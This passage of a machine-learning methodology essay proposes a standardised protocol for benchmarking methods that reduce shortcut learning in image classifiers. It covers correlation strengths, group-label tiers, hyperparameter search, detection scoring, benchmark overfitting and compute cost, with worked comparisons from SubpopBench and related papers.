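A protocol that varies only the correlation must keep the size of the training set and the frequency of each label and attribute constant. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) does this with training sets of 2,000 photographs, in which the main object and the spurious object each appear in half the images. At the strongest positive correlation, 975 images contain both objects, 975 contain neither, 25 contain only the main object, and 25 contain only the spurious object. Each version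 of the training set also needs an ERM baseline because, as the paper notes, a model may not use the correlation.

The test set should also stay the same when the strength of the training correlation changes. *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (2023) trains at six strengths, from no correlation to a perfect one, and inverts the correlation in the test set each time. At training strength α, a model that told two sets of classes apart by style alone would be right on a fraction 1 − α of the test images. Its accuracy would fall from 10% to 1% between α = 0.9 and α = 0.99 even if the model itself did not change. Müller and Berens avoid this by using the same inverted test distribution at every training strength.

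Their results show how much the strength matters. On Morpho-MNIST, no method improved much on ERM when the training agreement was 85% or lower. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points of AUROC. On OCT, AdvCl was competitive at 95% but not at 98%.

Testing at four shortcut strengths, such as 50%, 75%, 95% and 99%, would show where a method starts to help and whether it does harm when there is no shortcut. However, a dataset's smallest group limits the size of the 50% version. CelebA has only 1,387 blond men in its training set, so a version with four equal groups can have at most 5,548 images. If every strength has to use the same number of images, about 97% of the training set goes unused. Generating images is one way to avoid this limit. *Spawrious* used a text-to-image model to make about 152,000 images and an image-captioning model to filter out unsuitable ones. Its six fixed versions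 combine two kinds of shortcut with three levels of difficulty.

### Labels, tuning and the starting model

A result on SpuCoAnimals, the larger of SpuCo's two datasets, shows a problem that ranking within a tier prevents. The dataset has four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs), split by background into eight groups. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* tests its method, CaSN, both alone and with group-balanced training.

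| Method | Uses group labels in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.3 ± 4.1 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| CaSN | No | 84.3 ± 0.6 | 9.7 ± 2.7 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 50.7 ± 4.2 | 36.7 ± 0.6 |
| Group balancing | Yes | 49.9 ± 1.4 | 41.1 ± 2.7 |
| CaSN with group balancing | Yes | 50.5 ± 7.6 | 42.0 ± 0.8 |

CaSN with group balancing beats ERM by 33.7 points in the worst group, but it beats group balancing alone by only 0.9. Without group labels, CaSN beats ERM by 1.4 points. Both smaller differences are within the variation between runs, so almost all of the 33.7 points come from the balancing.

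Within a tier, each method should get the same number of trials, but the search ranges can differ. A method's developers could register its ranges before the search begins, so that the protocol does not exclude a value the method needs. If researchers saved the validation accuracy of every group at every checkpoint, they could apply a second selection rule without repeating the search. If that rule picked a different configuration, they would only need to train it on the final seeds.

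The choice of starting model, or backbone, can change how methods compare. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues ran ERM, JTT and DFR on Waterbirds with 11 combinations of architecture, pretraining method and pretraining data. With group labels available, DFR came first every time, but its lead over ERM ranged from 4.8 to 37.8 points. JTT beat ERM on six backbones, lost on four and tied on one. Testing a single backbone would have been enough to identify DFR as the best of the three, but not to measure its gain or to rank ERM and JTT.

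### Scores and hidden shortcuts

If each paper published the number of correct and incorrect predictions in every group, readers could calculate worst-group accuracy, mean group accuracy and precision for themselves. The interval should reflect both the number of test images and the variation between training runs. For the second part, a 95% interval for the mean of k runs with standard deviation s is

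mean ± t · s / √k

The 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.5 standard deviations each way with three runs (t = 4.30), but only 0.7 with ten runs, the number used in *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*.

Shortcuts the groups leave out need a separate test. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for covering narrow tasks and assuming shortcuts are known in advance. The best vision-language model it tested in mid-2025 scored 37.9% on a wider range of shortcuts. Müller and Berens cite a COVID-19 X-ray dataset in which nearly all positive cases came from one source. Models trained on it used laterality markers, annotations and image borders, so removing one of these cues would have left the others.

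One test could use a dataset with two shortcuts, such as UrbanCars, and release labels for only one. The organisers would withhold the other labels and measure how much the hidden shortcut changes accuracy, averaged over both values of the labelled shortcut. The hidden shortcut would need to be as strongly correlated with the class in the validation set as in the training set. If the validation set were balanced, as it is in UrbanCars, ordinary model selection would leak information about the hidden shortcut.

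### A format for detection

Detection methods produce different kinds of output, including lists of suspicious images, clusters, heatmaps and directions inside a network. A common format could be a score for how likely each training example is to go against the shortcut, with a short description of the suspected cue. JTT's error set already fits this format, with scores of 0 and 1. A clustering method could score each example by how rare its cluster is within its class.

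The protocol could then compare the scores with hidden group labels. If a method flags 300 training images in Waterbirds, and 180 of them are among the 240 that go against the shortcut, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. A version of the dataset with no correlation would show how often the method reports a shortcut that does not exist.

Good detection scores do not guarantee that the output is useful for mitigation, so a second track would pass every method's output to the same mitigation method, such as reweighting. Write E for the worst-group accuracy of ERM, D for the result with detected groups and T for the result with true groups. The share of the possible gain that detection delivers is

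(D − E) / (T − E)

With E = 60%, D = 81% and T = 90%, it is 70%. Delzer and Bender mostly tested correction with the true group labels, whereas the combined track would also include errors from detection. If a person has to turn a heatmap into group labels first, that time should count toward the label budget.

### GroupDRO, DFR and JTT under the protocol

SubpopBench is the best benchmark for trying these rules on real results, because it already uses the same data, backbone and number of trials for every method. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over three seeds.

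| Dataset | Group labels available | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Training and validation | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 72.0 ± 0.3 |
| Waterbirds | Validation only | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 71.0 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | None | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 71.2 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA | Training and validation | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 90.4 ± 0.1 | 70.0 ± 10.2 |
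| CelebA | Validation only | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 78.5 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 11.9 |
| CelebA | None | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 68.3 ± 0.9 | 73.7 ± 0.8 | 48.3 ± 1.5 |

GroupDRO uses labels in both sets, so its 19-point lead over JTT on CelebA may come from the extra training labels. DFR's lead over GroupDRO is more informative because DFR uses fewer labels. But these rows come from models selected on the test set, and on CelebA the lead is only 1.4 points. On Waterbirds the lead is 12.4 points, but GroupDRO's score is well below the 91.4% in its original paper, so it may have been poorly tuned.

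The rows with only validation group labels are the natural tier for both DFR and JTT, but the DFR in those rows is probably not the method Kirichenko and colleagues designed. According to Yang and colleagues, methods that work with groups switch to classes when training group labels are missing. DFR does not need training group labels, yet its scores on Waterbirds and MultiNLI do not change when validation group labels are removed. SubpopBench therefore seems to have balanced DFR's last layer by class even when validation group labels were available.

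Yang and colleagues' backbone experiment provides a better comparison for this tier. They made group labels available and selected models on validation data. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, DFR scored 90.2% on Waterbirds, JTT 74.3% and ERM 76.5%. DFR and JTT both use group labels only from the validation set, so the 15.9-point gap between them comes from a fair comparison, with one starting model and one selection rule. The comparison's main weakness is that the results have no standard deviations.

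Without group labels, the three methods can again be compared if the versions of GroupDRO and DFR used are ones that balance classes. CelebA is the better test because balancing the classes in the Waterbirds validation set also balances the backgrounds. On CelebA, the 95% intervals over seeds are 71.7–75.7% for DFR, 66.1–70.5% for GroupDRO and 44.6–52.0% for JTT. These intervals do not overlap, so DFR ranks first in this tier on CelebA.

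The last two rows also show the effect of a second selection rule. Without training labels, all three methods seem to train the same way whether or not validation labels exist. But switching from worst-group to worst-class selection lowers GroupDRO's score on CelebA by 10.2 points, DFR's by 12.6 and JTT's by 17.7, though JTT's drop is very uncertain because its results vary between seeds. The switch changes almost nothing on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues report an average drop of less than 2 points over all methods and datasets, but that average is a poor guide to the effect on CelebA.

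These comparisons cover one correlation strength per dataset and no hidden shortcuts. They justify ranking DFR above JTT in two tiers, but not an overall ranking of the three methods.

### Would standardisation hide where a method works?

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue that comparing methods under one standard setting can make one of them appear best. They studied seven methods for reducing unfair bias in models trained on tabular data. An earlier benchmark had compared these methods under a single hyperparameter setting and ranked one, HSIC, best on the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy.

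Ganesh and colleagues reused that benchmark's code but varied the batch size, learning rate and architecture. On the Adult dataset, two other methods, PRemover and DiffDP, matched or beat HSIC under some settings. With a large batch and a high learning rate, most of the strong methods failed to converge, while AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had not stood out before, scored well on fairness. HSIC also did not clearly win on two small datasets, probably because it estimates dependence by comparing examples within a batch, and the batches used for these datasets were small.

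After a search over settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. Ganesh and colleagues suggest choosing among them by other criteria, such as training time. On the KDDCensus dataset, training took 6 minutes 50 seconds with DiffDP, almost the same as with ERM, and just over 10 minutes with HSIC.

This is strong evidence against fixing the hyperparameters, but weaker evidence against fixing the search budget, because a shared search still lets each method find its own settings. The protocol could also report how scores vary over all 20 configurations, to show which methods work only after careful tuning. The agreement between tuned methods may be somewhat overstated, because Ganesh and colleagues compared the best individual runs across random seeds as well as settings, which favours lucky runs. Their main fairness measure was demographic parity, which compares how often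 different groups receive positive predictions, so the effect on worst-group accuracy could be larger or smaller.

A related objection is that equal settings may suit some methods better than others, and SubpopBench may be an example. Its search for image models covers the learning rate, the batch size and each method's own parameters, but not weight decay, which earlier work found important for GroupDRO. This omission could explain part of GroupDRO's low score on Waterbirds, although GroupDRO did well on CelebA with the same search. Müller and Berens instead let the training length vary. On Morpho-MNIST, MINE needed 4,451 epochs to converge and ERM 97. Letting each method converge seems reasonable, provided the results include the compute used.

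### Overfitting and cost

Results on a fixed benchmark also become less reliable as researchers keep reusing it. If 20 equally good methods had independent errors of 1.1 points on the Waterbirds test set, the best would appear about 2 points better than the average. The lead would be smaller in practice because the methods are tested on the same images, but it could still decide a close ranking. Over time, researchers may also design methods around the benchmark's particular shortcuts. *Spawrious* lists over-saturation among the problems of earlier benchmarks.

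The organisers could reduce the first problem by keeping the final test labels private and limiting the number of submissions. For the second, they could replace the hidden shortcut every year and rerun the leading methods. Generated images would make this cheaper, though the image generator could introduce its own shortcuts.

The most practical objection is the amount of computing time required. Testing 10 methods on 5 datasets at 4 correlation strengths makes 200 combinations. Each needs 20 search runs and 3 final runs, which makes 4,600 runs for one supervision tier. If each run took an hour on one graphics processor, they would take 192 days in total, or 24 days on eight processors.

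That is a lot for a paper proposing one method, but it is less than half the number of runs in SubpopBench. Tuning at only one strength would cut the total to 1,600, but the chosen settings might not suit the other strengths. Methods such as DFR would also need much less compute per run, because they can reuse the ERM models and train only a new last layer. Using ten final seeds instead of three would add 1,400 runs and make the intervals much narrower, so it may be a better use of compute than a longer search.

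Under a fixed protocol, the baselines would only have to be run and published once. Developers of a new method would then need 460 runs of their own and could copy the baseline results without the mismatches that now make copied numbers unreliable.
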